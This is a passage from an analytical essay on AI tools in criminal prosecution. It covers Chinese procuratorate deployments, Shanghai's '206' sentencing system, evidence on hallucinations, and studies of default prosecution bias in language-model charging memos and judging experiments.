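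Shanghai's figure is also a minimum, and current models may do considerably better on simple tasks such as finding a date. Measuring that improvement could be difficult because the office requires only 85% accuracy in the data that the supplier prepares for its corpus, including the test material. If 15% of the answers in a test set were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, because it would disagree with the wrong ones. A supplier that wanted to prove 90% accuracy would need a more accurate test set, ideally one compiled by prosecutors who had read the complete files.

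### Shandong and the local DeepSeek installations

Prosecutors in Shandong already use their system, while Shanghai's upgrade is still planned. Wang and Li report that development began in June 2024 with Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen language models, among others. The provincial procuratorate installed the system at provincial, city and district level in early 2025. It covers seven common offences, including dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft. By April 2026 it had assisted with more than 27,000 criminal cases, and users had called its functions more than a million times.

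These official usage figures suggest that the system has moved beyond demonstrations. They work out to about 37 calls per case. The article doesn't define a call, but it is probably one request to the software, such as summarising a document. A high number could mean that prosecutors find the software useful, or that they often have to ask again because the first answer was poor. The article gives no figures for errors or for how often prosecutors changed the output.

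It does include an account by a user, Liu Mengya, a prosecutor in Jinan, the provincial capital. She says the file in a case with several suspects can run from a dozen to more than a hundred volumes, and used to take several weeks to read. The system now quickly produces reading notes in five parts: basic information, the procedural history, the main facts, the findings and an analysis of contradictions. The prosecutor can then decide the facts after careful thought and a first-hand review.

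Liu doesn't say how long that first-hand review takes, though much depends on it. If prosecutors still read all the volumes, the system mostly saves them the time it took to write notes. If they read the notes and only a selection of pages, it saves them weeks, but the notes then largely determine which evidence they see. The large time savings that make these systems attractive probably require prosecutors to read selectively.

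Anhui's province-wide system raises a similar problem. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice cites official reports that prosecutors had used the system in thousands of cases and spent much less time on review. The Institute also found that Chinese procuratorates organise AI training locally and generally make it optional, so a prosecutor could start using such a system without learning where it tends to fail.

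Some smaller offices set up their own systems instead of waiting for a provincial one. In February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the procuratorate of Jinghai District in Tianjin installed a version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own server. Global Times' *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025) reports that the office trained the model further on its own case data and built databases for fraud, contract fraud and official writing. The system also proposes sentence and fine ranges in dangerous driving cases. At about the same time, prosecutors in Shaanxi province held a training session on DeepSeek and proposed installing it locally.

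*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by March 2025. The count doesn't show how many procuratorates had done so.

A local server keeps confidential files inside the office, but it may also leave a district procuratorate to test the model by itself, with few cases and few technical staff. If an office tested the software on 50 past cases and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%. A province could run a much larger test and share the results with every district.

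Accuracy figures are rare in these early announcements. One comes from a justice bureau, which is a government office and not a procuratorate, in Zhanjiang, Guangdong province. According to Global Times, the bureau says its DeepSeek system accurately identifies the key points of a dispute in 85% of cases. By that figure, the system gets them wrong or incomplete in about one case in seven, though the result may still be an achievement, as the newspaper presents it. In the same article, Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law, praises the efficiency of such tools but warns against relying on them too heavily, especially in criminal cases.

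### Evidence about errors

The most relevant independent evidence comes from Feng and Shen (2026), two legal scholars at Renmin University in Beijing. For *Categorized Regulation of Large-scale Model Hallucinations In Legal Scenarios*, they interviewed people about how Chinese public authorities use language models. They found that models had already hallucinated in three ways, by inventing provisions of law, stating false facts, and applying the law wrongly to the facts. The interviews establish that such errors happen in official work, but they can't establish how often.

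Source links would help with some of these errors more than others. A prosecutor can look up an invented provision in a law database and compare a false fact with the page it supposedly came from. Mistakes in applying the law to the facts are harder to catch. If the software writes that Lind's declined card proves she knew she hadn't paid, it may have stated both the card record and the law of theft correctly. The mistake is in the reasoning that connects them, and a prosecutor can't find it by checking the file, only by working through the question independently.

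Feng and Shen also ran tests on drunk-driving cases, covering decisions by the police, procuratorates and courts. The hallucinations concentrated at one or two decision points. If other offences show a similar pattern, an office could tell prosecutors to check those points by hand in every case and spend less time on the rest. The 65% calculation's assumption that errors are independent would also be a poor fit. But the pattern may not hold for fraud or for a fight with six witnesses, because drunk driving is a fairly standard offence in which a blood test settles much of the case.

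*Mitigating Secondary Hallucinations in Judicial RAG Systems* (2026), a Chinese study of retrieval in legal work, argues that software that finds authoritative documents before answering can still connect them wrongly, combine them into a false statement, or steer the reader towards one conclusion. The documents then make the error look more credible. The study proposes making it compulsory to trace generated text to its sources, which is sensible as long as people read those sources.

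A civil case in Beijing shows why. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, a lawyer gave the Tongzhou District Court two reference cases that matched the dispute almost perfectly. The judge, Zheng Jizhe, noticed that the format was unusual and looked them up. Both cases existed, but the real judgments were completely different from the text the lawyer had submitted. One was about a private loan, while the dispute was about shares that one person held on another's behalf. Checking only that the case numbers were real would not have revealed the problem.

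Chinese prosecutors do not seem to have published comparable accounts of mistakes in their own systems. They have little reason to publish them while their superiors are promoting the technology, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence that the systems work well. In Procuratorate Daily, Fei and Wu (2025), of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, call for a dedicated channel for prosecutors to report AI errors, reviews of what went wrong, and regular accuracy tests. They support the use of AI in prosecution and describe it as a "second pair of eyes" for reviewing evidence. Their proposal suggests that many offices had no such reporting channel at the end of 2025.

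In its specification, the Shanghai People's Procuratorate says it wants users to be able to rate and comment on each answer from its office assistant, which helps with meetings, vehicles and computer maintenance. It doesn't list a similar function for the evidence review screen, and it doesn't ask the supplier to count how often prosecutors edit a conclusion or cancel a confirmation.

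## Recommending a sentence or a charge

A prosecutor can check a summary by comparing each statement with the file. When software proposes a sentence, a charge or detention, the file has no answer to compare it with. The only full check is to work out the answer again from the evidence and the law, which uses up most of the time the proposal saves. It is also hard to show that a proposal is wrong. If the software proposes a sentence of eight months and the prosecutor prefers six, both may be lawful, and the prosecutor has to find a reason to depart from the proposal.

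A recommended sentence is easier to check if the software shows its steps. In an invented example, the starting sentence for a theft is ten months, a confession takes off 20% and repayment takes off 10%. The result is 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or seven months, and a prosecutor can dispute any of the three numbers. If the software reports only that similar offenders received seven months, the prosecutor has to ask how similar they were.

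### Shanghai's "206" system

Shanghai's "206" system, the best-known Chinese system that proposes outcomes, began before LLMs came into general use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes it using a January 2019 report. The Shanghai Higher People's Court developed it as a database of criminal cases, case-handling software and a network platform. Sentencing software in China is older still. Developers completed one system in 1993, and a district court in Zibo, Shandong, built another with technology companies in 2006.

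The core of the "206" system is similar-case matching, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin's summary of their research on it. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and deep learning algorithms trained on past verdicts compare it with earlier cases on more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The software returns similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the sentence. Wu and Lin write that Shanghai expects to use the system in all criminal cases.

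Courts in Canada, Australia, Japan and several other countries have used a more modest design, the sentencing information system. Cai Xilei, a law professor in Beijing, describes how these systems let judges search past judgments and see which factors mattered and how widely the sentences varied. The judge then decides the sentence.

Some Chinese offices use a risk score to help decide whether to detain a suspect. Guo and Yang describe one from the procuratorate in Yuncheng, Shanxi province. It has 60 variables covering the crime and the suspect's later behaviour and physical and mental condition, and it assigns points by level of risk. A system from the Shanghai court uses 32 indicators, and one in Guangzhou's Nansha District uses 43. The official enters the information, reads the score and decides.

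Chinese law generally allows detention before trial only if there is evidence of a crime, a prison sentence is possible, and bail would not prevent dangers such as flight or a new offence. A predicted sentence is therefore also relevant to detention, and a prediction that is too high could make detention seem more justified than it is. The mistake would be hard to discover later, because nobody finds out what a detained suspect would have done on bail.

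### Using the prediction in plea talks

Wu and Lin report that prosecutors may show suspects the prediction when discussing a guilty plea. In their example, the prosecutor tells a suspect that the AI system predicts a sentence of three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end if the suspect pleads guilty.

The offer may be worth less than it sounds. If most past defendants pleaded guilty, most sentences in the database probably already include a guilty-plea discount. Three years would then be at the lenient end of the ordinary range for someone who pleaded guilty, and the suspect would give up a trial for little in return. The software may well separate cases with guilty pleas from those without, but the suspect would need to know whether it does. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

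A more basic problem is that figures for typical sentences can mislead a defendant who might be innocent. Suppose a prosecutor told Mara Lind, from the invented shop theft case, that people like her usually receive four to six months. That figure would be based on people whom courts had convicted, so it couldn't be used to predict whether a court would convict her once it saw the record of her declined card. But she might reasonably take it as a forecast of what would happen if she refused the offer.

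### What a language model adds

An LLM mainly improves such a system by reading the case. According to Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), older methods often matched documents because their structure was similar and missed the facts that affect a judgment. The language models they used could take in only a limited length of text, and the similarity scores were noisy and hard to explain. In the paper's new method, an LLM first extracts the elements of the case and describes the relevant law, and the matching is based on those. For example, two theft reports may share most of their words even though only one of the customers tried to pay, and an LLM is more likely to pick up that difference.

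In its specification, the Shanghai procuratorate plans to add this ability to existing sentencing tools. The sentencing aid will read the file, apply sentencing rules and offer both "standardised" and "AI" sentencing. The document doesn't explain what should happen if the two figures differ.

In the same plan, similar-case matching starts only after the prosecutor has confirmed the elements of the case. This is a good point for a check, since confirming that the victim has forgiven the suspect may only require reading one letter. The description of the sentencing aid includes no such step. If the model missed a handwritten letter of forgiveness, the proposed sentence would probably be too high, and it would look the same as a correct one.

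An LLM can also write reasons for its proposal. These help if they include facts that the prosecutor can check. But a model can write equally fluent reasons for a six-month sentence as for a ten-month one, so fluency is weak evidence that the proposed sentence is right.

### What Wu and Lin found

Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025) provides the most useful evidence on "206", using data from Shanghai's procuratorate and their own fieldwork. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of the others, so the rejection rate was about 30% lower with AI support. Wu and Lin also think that the system reduces arbitrary detention and makes sentences more consistent, but their summary gives no figures for either.

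The fieldwork was less encouraging. When prosecutors saw the recommended sentence first, they found it very hard to choose a different one, even when the facts might have justified it. This effect, known as anchoring, is plausible, but measuring its size would take an experiment. Wu and Lin also warn that officials could avoid responsibility for a wrong sentence by blaming the algorithm or its developer. The full study identifies further problems with the use of the system and the accuracy of its output.

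These findings concern a system built around similar-case matching, so they are weak evidence about LLMs, which may read a case better but may also make different mistakes.

A second limitation of the percentages is that the cases with AI support may have been easier. In an invented example where AI has no effect, judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the software. But prosecutors use it mostly for simple cases, which make up 86% of the AI group and 52% of the comparison group.

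| | Simple cases | Accepted | Complex cases | Accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases with AI | 860 | 688 | 140 | 70 | 758 (75.8%) |
| 1,000 cases without AI | 520 | 416 | 480 | 240 | 656 (65.6%) |

This reproduces both of Wu and Lin's acceptance figures even if the software has no effect. The same mix of cases can also reproduce the time saving. If a simple case takes ten days and a complex one takes twenty, the average is 11.4 days in the AI group, 23% less than the 14.8 days in the other group.

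The example doesn't show that "206" has no effect. If prosecutors had mainly used it for difficult cases, its real benefit would be larger than the measured one. Wu and Lin's summary doesn't give the number of cases, the period or the mix of offences, so a reader can't tell the direction of the bias. It would help to know why some cases had no AI support, although the city expects to use the system in all of them. Those cases may be older, involve offences that the system handles poorly, or come from prosecutors who avoid it.

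It would be fairer to compare similar cases within one offence, such as drunk driving by people with no record. Better still, an office could choose at random which cases get a proposal. It could do this without treating anyone unfairly, since offices already handle cases both with and without proposals.

### Why acceptance is a weak test of quality

Even if the software did cause the higher acceptance rate, the sentences might be no better. In plea cases, Chinese courts must generally accept the prosecutor's proposal. Yan Zhaohua, a legal scholar at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that a court should depart from it only when the case doesn't meet the conditions for a plea or the proposal is clearly improper. A judge who follows this advice would accept a sentence that seems somewhat too long, so acceptance shows only that the proposal wasn't clearly wrong.

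Prosecutors can also change a recommendation that a judge disagrees with. China Services Info's *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas* reports that a national guideline sets out how to do this. If an office counts the adjusted version as accepted, its acceptance rate partly measures how willing its prosecutors are to change their recommendations.

National acceptance rates are far higher than either figure from Shanghai. Xu Quanzhi (2024), citing the national procuratorate, puts the rate in plea cases at over 95% in 2022 and 97% in early 2023. The Shanghai data may include cases without a plea, come from earlier years or use a stricter definition of acceptance. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly until the reason for the difference is known.

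It also matters whether the proposal gives a range or a fixed term. A judge who would have imposed ten months can accept a proposal of eight to twelve months but has to reject or tolerate one of exactly eight. *Bindingness or Determinacy* (Lin and Li, 2026), a study of drunk-driving cases, found that fixed-term proposals act as an anchor and that prosecutors have gradually narrowed judges' room to decide by making their proposals more exact. If so, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect the proposal's influence on the judge.

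Judges in Shanghai can use "206" too. Suppose past courts gave sentences two months too long for a certain kind of theft, and the software learned from those verdicts. The prosecutor sees a recommendation of eight months and proposes it, and the judge sees the same recommendation and agrees. The prosecutor's office would record the agreement as a success, although both officials had relied on the same flawed sentencing history.

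Prosecutors have also had their own reasons to propose what judges would accept. In October 2024 the Supreme People's Procuratorate abolished its system of performance indicators and stopped ranking local offices on their casework data. That probably made acceptance rates a little more informative, since offices now have less reason to try to raise them.

Appeal figures have the same problem as the comparison in Shanghai. The Supreme People's Procuratorate reports that 96.9% of first-instance judgments in plea cases were accepted without appeal in 2025, 33.4 percentage points more than in cases without a plea. But people who have admitted guilt and agreed to a sentence would presumably appeal less often anyway.

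Chinese legal scholars have questioned for several years whether a court's acceptance of a prosecutor's sentencing proposal shows that the proposal is right. Zhou Guangquan (2020), a criminal law professor, holds that the offender's culpability is the only measure of a correct sentence and that acceptance rates are plainly not the key. Wang Yijue (2025) applies a similar view to AI. She argues that an accurate prediction of a court's decision is not necessarily a just sentence, and that software meant to assist a decision may come to lead it. Sun Changyong (2025) wants the legislature to repeal the rule that courts must generally accept prosecutors' proposals, arguing that it mixes prosecuting with judging. Repeal would make acceptance a better test of a proposal, since judges would be freer to disagree.

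In the most convincing test, experienced judges would sentence a sample of cases from the evidence alone. Researchers could then compare the judges' sentences with those that prosecutors proposed with and without the software. The judges' disagreements with each other would show how much variation is normal.

### Can software choose the charge?

Some writers want to use software for more than sentencing. *人工智能辅助定罪的进展、理论与应用*, an article on AI-assisted conviction, argues that software can help determine the offence itself and that plea cases are an especially good opportunity for this. However, an admission may establish what happened without establishing which crime it was. For example, Lind could admit everything the security guard saw and still not have been dishonest.

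Pulvino and colleagues note that some American prosecution offices already report using AI to draft charging documents, which amounts to a recommendation if the model also picks the charge.

*How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* (2026), an essay by Andrews and McCants in The New Atlantis, makes a full argument against letting a model choose the charge. Their main example is a case from the office where one of them was a trial attorney. In June 2021, someone in a car fired shots during an encounter with a sheriff's deputy on a highway in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder but chose aggravated assault on a peace officer.

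To prove attempted first-degree murder, she would have needed to show a deliberate intent to kill and a substantial step towards doing so. New Mexico courts do not presume that intent from the firing of a gun alone. The deputy's dashboard camera had recorded the sound of shots, but it didn't show the suspect, and no shot had hit the deputy's car. The defence could argue that the sounds were warning shots, fireworks or an engine backfiring. The assault charge didn't require proof of an intent to kill and carried a comparable sentence. The case ended in a conviction.

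Andrews and McCants conclude from this that charging takes judgement about what a jury will believe and what would be proportionate, as well as knowledge of the statute. That seems right, but a current LLM could probably do some of the same reasoning, such as listing those defence theories and identifying the lack of evidence about intent.

Their demonstration is not a fair test of this. They suggest giving Claude and ChatGPT a news report of the incident and asking each for a charging memorandum. They write that one model may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault, and that each will probably invent facts, such as body-camera footage. But the early news reports wrongly said that several shots had hit the car, which would be much stronger evidence of intent to kill. A human prosecutor who had only the news report might also have chosen attempted murder. A fair test would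 give the models and several prosecutors the actual case file.

They also argue that a legitimate charge needs a named person who takes responsibility for it. In Albuquerque, the prosecutor signed the decision and had to defend it against motions, before a jury and possibly on appeal. One objection is that a prosecutor who uses AI also signs the charge. The Justice Speakers Institute states in its guidance that prosecutors are accountable when AI-assisted work is wrong.

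This answers only part of the argument. A rule can make a prosecutor take the blame for a charge even if she has no reasons of her own for it. If she adopted a proposal because it looked sensible, she may be unable to explain to a judge why she charged attempted murder rather than assault. Wu and Lin's concern about officials blaming the algorithm suggests that some would also try to avoid the blame. A legitimate charge therefore needs a person who has her own reasons for it, though she can still consider a proposal and test it.

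Andrews and McCants are less convincing when they say that an LLM's output has no audit trail. Whether a record exists depends largely on how an office sets up its software. The office can keep the prompt, the model version, the documents the model received and every draft. Human charging decisions often leave less of a record. Andrews and McCants acknowledge that none of the judgement behind the Albuquerque charge appears in the complaint or the indictment.

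A record of what went into the model and what came out has limits, because the reasons the model writes may not be what produced its answer. People also explain their decisions in ways that leave out what moved them, but a judge or supervisor can question a prosecutor about her reasons and hold her to her answers.

Another of their conditions is that the same facts and rules should always produce the same result. Chatbots often don't meet this condition, although an office can make a model much more consistent by keeping its version and settings the same. Human prosecutors wouldn't meet it either. In the Albuquerque case, the law allowed a charge of attempted murder, so a different prosecutor in the same office might have brought it, and the same prosecutor might have decided differently after losing a similar trial. The essay doesn't give a figure for how often prosecutors disagree about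 the same file. Without one, a disagreement between two chatbots doesn't show that chatbots are less consistent than people.

Consistency can also make errors harder to notice. Defence lawyers may notice one prosecutor overcharging shop thefts when others in her office don't. They lose that comparison if every prosecutor follows a model with the same fault, and the overcharging becomes normal practice.

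The argument's most ambitious claim is that greater accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because better text would only make it easier to mistake fluency for judgement. People facing charges might disagree. Suppose prosecutors working alone brought a clearly unjustified charge in six cases out of 100, and those who followed a model did so in two. Four people in every 100 would avoid a wrongful prosecution, and it would be hard to convince them that the source of the reasoning mattered more.

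But someone would first have to establish those error rates, which is difficult for charging decisions. The conviction in Albuquerque doesn't prove that an attempted murder charge would have failed. Experts could agree that certain charges had no basis, but in many cases they would disagree about which of two lawful charges was better. Andrews and McCants's argument is strongest in those cases, because without an agreed right answer, it matters more that someone can give reasons for the choice and that others can challenge those reasons.

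The essay also raises a practical concern about training. Junior prosecutors learn to judge cases by doing the work that AI now shortens and having a supervisor correct it. The essay offers no evidence that this learning has declined, but the risk is serious, because people who can't choose a charge without help can't review one properly. An office could protect the training by having juniors write their own memorandum first.

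They propose instead that prosecutors write down and approve the office's charging standards, then use AI only to flag cases that depart from them. The prosecutor would explain each departure, and the office would revise the standards as the law changed or mistakes were found.

If an office could write rules that gave the right charge for every set of facts, it would have much less need for a prosecutor's judgement. The dispute over intent in Albuquerque suggests it can't, in which case a system that always gives the same answer will sometimes give a bad one. The plan would work best for offences with clear thresholds, such as drunk driving with a blood test. Flags also have a drawback, since a prosecutor who has to explain every departure from the standard, but never has to explain following it, will probably depart less often than she should.

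A prosecutor could reduce that pressure by writing down a charge and her reasons before she opens the software's proposal. Wu and Lin suggest a similar order for judges, who would form an initial opinion before consulting the software. In Albuquerque, the prosecutor would then have read a recommendation of attempted murder alongside her own note that the evidence of intent was weak.

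## Does the model lean towards prosecution?

Pulvino and colleagues use the term "default bias" for a model's consistent tendency to favour one outcome regardless of the facts. A default bias towards prosecution would be worse than recommending the wrong charge in one case, which may only mean that the model misread the file.

Default bias differs from factual error because every sentence in a biased memo may be true, as in the summary of Mara Lind's invented shop theft case that left out the till log. Default bias leads a model to treat different facts in the same way, unlike racial bias, which leads it to treat two suspects differently on the same facts.

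A leaning towards prosecution can be appropriate. Voters may have elected a district attorney who promised strict enforcement, and a model that recommends charges in 90% of cases may be right if 90% of the files justify them. Pulvino and colleagues worry about leanings that are hidden, unintended or contrary to the office's policy. A researcher can detect such a leaning only by changing the facts and checking whether the recommendation changes too.

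### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

Pulvino and colleagues obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and randomly chose 20. Each described an arrest for shoplifting, drug possession or possession with intent to sell. They made 30 versions of each report, all of which stated the suspect's race. Half used names common among Black men and half used names common among White men.

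They then wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw. In eight reports the flaw was minor, such as a small inconsistency. In four it was moderate and cast doubt on the reliability or admissibility of some evidence. In the other eight it was severe, meaning a critical gap in the evidence or a breach of the suspect's constitutional rights.

The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received each version with four prompts. A short prosecutor prompt asked for a memo recommending whether to charge or dismiss. A longer one asked for a fuller analysis, mentioned the office's limited resources and included diversion as an option, which means sending the suspect to a programme such as counselling instead of prosecuting. The other two prompts, one short and one long, came from a defence lawyer. The model answered every combination 30 times, producing over 140,000 memos. Each memo had a score on a 100-point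 scale, where a score above 50 favours prosecution.

The study's regression coefficients give these average scores for a Black suspect:

| Prompt | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, long | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, long | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of bias, because all 20 reports ended in an arrest and nobody asked prosecutors to score the same files. A report of a high school student with a marijuana vape averaged 68.5, and one of a $13 shop theft averaged 70.9. Many American offices would dismiss or divert such cases, but others would charge them.

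The scores for reports with severe flaws are much stronger evidence. They still favoured prosecution under both short prompts, and averaged only just below 50 under the long prosecutor prompt. Moderate flaws lowered the score by one to six points, which seems too little for a problem that could undermine part of the case, though only four reports had a moderate flaw.

The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do, so a score of 85 may be a reasonable prediction about a strict prosecutor. The study's summary suggests that the model recommended prosecution while working for the defence, but the score doesn't show that.

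The number of memos also makes the study look larger than it is. Thousands of repetitions give a precise average for each report, but they can't show how the model would treat kinds of cases that the 20 reports don't cover.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

When a memo did mention a legal problem, the average score was 44.95, but the model still recommended prosecution in 36.42% of those cases. Pulvino and colleagues think the model sometimes treated a constitutional breach as one consideration alongside public safety and the seriousness of the offence. A breach can decide the case, because an American court will usually exclude evidence the police found in an unlawful search.

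In one report, the police stopped someone whose only recorded conduct was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk. They searched the person and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs from evidence, and without them there would be no case. The memo recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crime.

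A shoplifting memo was closer to Lind's case. The police report mentioned the defendants "paying for the items", but the model ignored this and predicted charges because they had hidden goods and passed the last till. In a drug case, the model wrote that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted a prosecution. It did better with obvious problems, recommending dismissal when a report stated that the police had misidentified the suspects.

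The study searched the memos for keywords to measure how often the model noticed a flaw, so the true rate is hard to know. The list includes "misidentified", "unconstitutional" and "weak", but not "unlawful search" or "suppress". A memo that correctly warned that a court would suppress the drugs could count as having missed the problem. The list also includes "accused", which could appear in almost any memo about a crime, whether or not the model noticed a flaw. The scores are better evidence than the keyword counts because they show whether the flaw changed the recommendation.

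The long prompts led the model to mention more legal issues and produced lower scores. This may be partly because memos from the short prompts were often only one to three sentences long. The difference matters in everyday use because a prosecutor in a hurry would probably type something closer to the short prompt. Andrews and McCants write in The New Atlantis that prosecutors increasingly use consumer chatbots to produce charging documents.

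### The result on race

Pulvino and colleagues expected to find racial bias, but White suspects scored on average 0.45 points higher than Black suspects, a difference that could be due to chance. They estimate that their design could detect differences of roughly 0.9 to 2.5 points, so the model probably didn't treat Black and White suspects very differently in these files. They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to reduce racial bias may have worked, or that the model leaned so strongly towards prosecution that a suspect's name made little difference.

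A model that treats Black and White people equally could still widen a racial gap. Suppose the police in a county arrest 200 Black people and 100 White people for the same minor offence, and the office normally diverts half of each group. If prosecutors start following a model that recommends charging everyone, they will prosecute 100 more Black people and 50 more White people. Pulvino and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some state prosecutors use their discretion to offset racial disparities in the cases they receive. A model that always recommended charges would work against those efforts.

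Removing information about race wouldn't solve the problem. Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* describes software that automatically deletes this information from case narratives. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Yolo County, California, piloted it on thousands of cases. The software can keep a prosecutor from reacting to a suspect's race, but a model that ignores an unlawful search will probably ignore it in the redacted report too.

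### Do newer models do the same?

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Pulvino and colleagues argue that the concern will also apply to later models, partly because of their training data. Police reports, charging documents and press releases probably outnumber public writing by the defence, and cases that prosecutors dismiss or divert leave few documents. Newer models are trained on much the same material. Pulvino and colleagues also expect each generation to have its own leanings, which people will find only by testing for them in a specific field. They even suggest that a more perceptive model could be more affected by race, because it would detect cues that an older one missed.

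These are good reasons to test new models, but they aren't evidence of how those models behave. Developers can correct some of the imbalance in later training, and newer models reason much better about law.

Better legal knowledge may not be enough, though. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Peoples in which GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 identified the relevant legal issue in hypothetical cases, including some about searches and seizures. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have had some of the legal knowledge that it failed to apply to police reports. Pulvino and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might spot an issue in an academic question but miss it in a real file, so a good score on a law exam wouldn't rule out a default bias.

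Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the charging experiment with a 2026 model. The nearest test is *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), which uses Chinese prosecutors' decisions. Chinese prosecutors can decline a case because the law bars it, because the evidence is insufficient, or at their discretion. A discretionary refusal requires that the evidence prove a crime, that the circumstances be minor, and that punishment be unnecessary.

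The study scores models with F1, which combines precision (how many of the cases that the model put in a category belong there) and recall (how many of the category's cases it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a basic prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.86 for insufficient evidence, 0.85 for legal bars and 0.66 for discretionary refusals, where 1 is a perfect score. This suggests that a current model can recognise many cases that shouldn't go ahead, but does worse when the only reason to stop is that prosecution would be pointless or too harsh.

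The lower F1 score doesn't prove that the model leans towards prosecution, because it doesn't show whether the model predicted prosecution for those suspects or confused one kind of refusal to prosecute with another. Discretionary decisions are also harder to predict, because two prosecutors might reasonably disagree. Under the definition, surrender, compensation and the victim's forgiveness are reasons for leniency but aren't enough on their own.

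### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

Experiments on judging give a different picture of current models. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman was badly injured in a car accident, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full amount. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

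In half of the versions, a clear rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, a looser standard pointed to the state where both people had lived. The researchers also varied the location of the accident and which person seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions. Neither favoured the more sympathetic person. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%.

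Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but GPT-4.1 did so in only half of its runs. It always followed the law when the law was a standard and never when it was a rule, apparently because it chose the law of the shared home state in every run. The overall accuracy figure hid this default bias by making the results look like guessing. The case had nothing to do with crime.

An earlier experiment found a possible leaning towards the prosecution in a criminal case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether an earlier decision supported the conviction. The defendant's character had no significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions, whereas 31 federal judges had been more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent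 supported them and about 76% when it supported overturning them.

GPT-4o therefore responded to precedent, but it still upheld three out of four convictions that the precedent counted against. The precedent wasn't binding, so these weren't necessarily errors. But Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding the lower court, perhaps because most appeals fail. When they asked the model to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar, it disagreed much more often in the cases where precedent favoured reversal. This suggests an office could reduce some leanings by rewording the task.

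The experiment's design may also partly explain why GPT-4o did not respond to sympathy for the defendant. The researchers gave it summaries of the longest documents, and these could have left out some details about the defendant. When they gave newer models the full documents, some did respond to sympathy, and in one test Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

Ignoring sympathy is usually a merit in a judge, because the rule shouldn't change for a likeable person. Posner and Saran are less sure. They point out that many legal scholars think judges should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice, and that GPT-4o decided more like law students than like experienced judges.

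The facts that create sympathy for a suspect are often part of the legal test a prosecutor must apply. English prosecutors must consider a suspect's age and maturity, and Chinese prosecutors can consider forgiveness and repayment. A model that established every element of theft against a child but didn't consider such facts would have applied only part of the test.

The experiments don't show that GPT-5 would make this mistake, because they tested its response to facts that the law treats as irrelevant, whereas the public interest test makes similar facts relevant. A model that follows rules closely might apply a written public interest test very well. It would have more difficulty with unwritten reasons, such as a local decision to stop charging people with possessing small amounts of drugs.

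Pulvino and colleagues see a danger to democracy if prosecutors defer to a model. The company that built it would gain influence over policies that voters meant to control, and electing a new district attorney wouldn't change the model. An office could reduce this risk by including its own charging policy in the prompt, but it would need to check that the model followed the policy.

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-5 written arguments from both sides, which a charging tool usually doesn't get. In Lind's case, the model would probably see only the police file, with nobody arguing that she thought she had paid. GPT-5's perfect score may therefore overstate its ability to find a flaw that no one has pointed out.

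### Testing a tool with paired files

A prosecution office could test for default bias with pairs of files that differ in only one respect. For example, the till log in Lind's file could record no scans in one version, and eight scans and a declined card in the other. A useful tool should recommend charges less often for the second version, or at least identify her honesty as the main question.

Another pair of files could test how the model responds to a legal flaw. In both files, a police officer finds drugs in a man's pocket, but only one file records a lawful reason for the search. Before anyone runs the tool, experienced lawyers should decide what difference this ought to make. The answer depends on the country, since an English judge has more discretion than an American one to admit evidence from an unlawful search.

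Pairs of files in which only one file justifies a charge reveal a bias that ordinary accuracy can hide. If 90% of an office's files justify prosecution, a tool that always recommends charges will be right 90% of the time. Given 100 of these pairs, the same tool will wrongly recommend a charge for one file in every pair, so it won't get both files right in any of them.

The test should include some changes that ought not to affect the recommendation. Changing only the suspect's name would test for racial bias, and changing only the street would show how much the recommendation varies by chance. Other pairs of files could test the public interest stage, for example by making the suspect 19 in one file and 45 in the other, or by adding to one file that she had repaid the shop.

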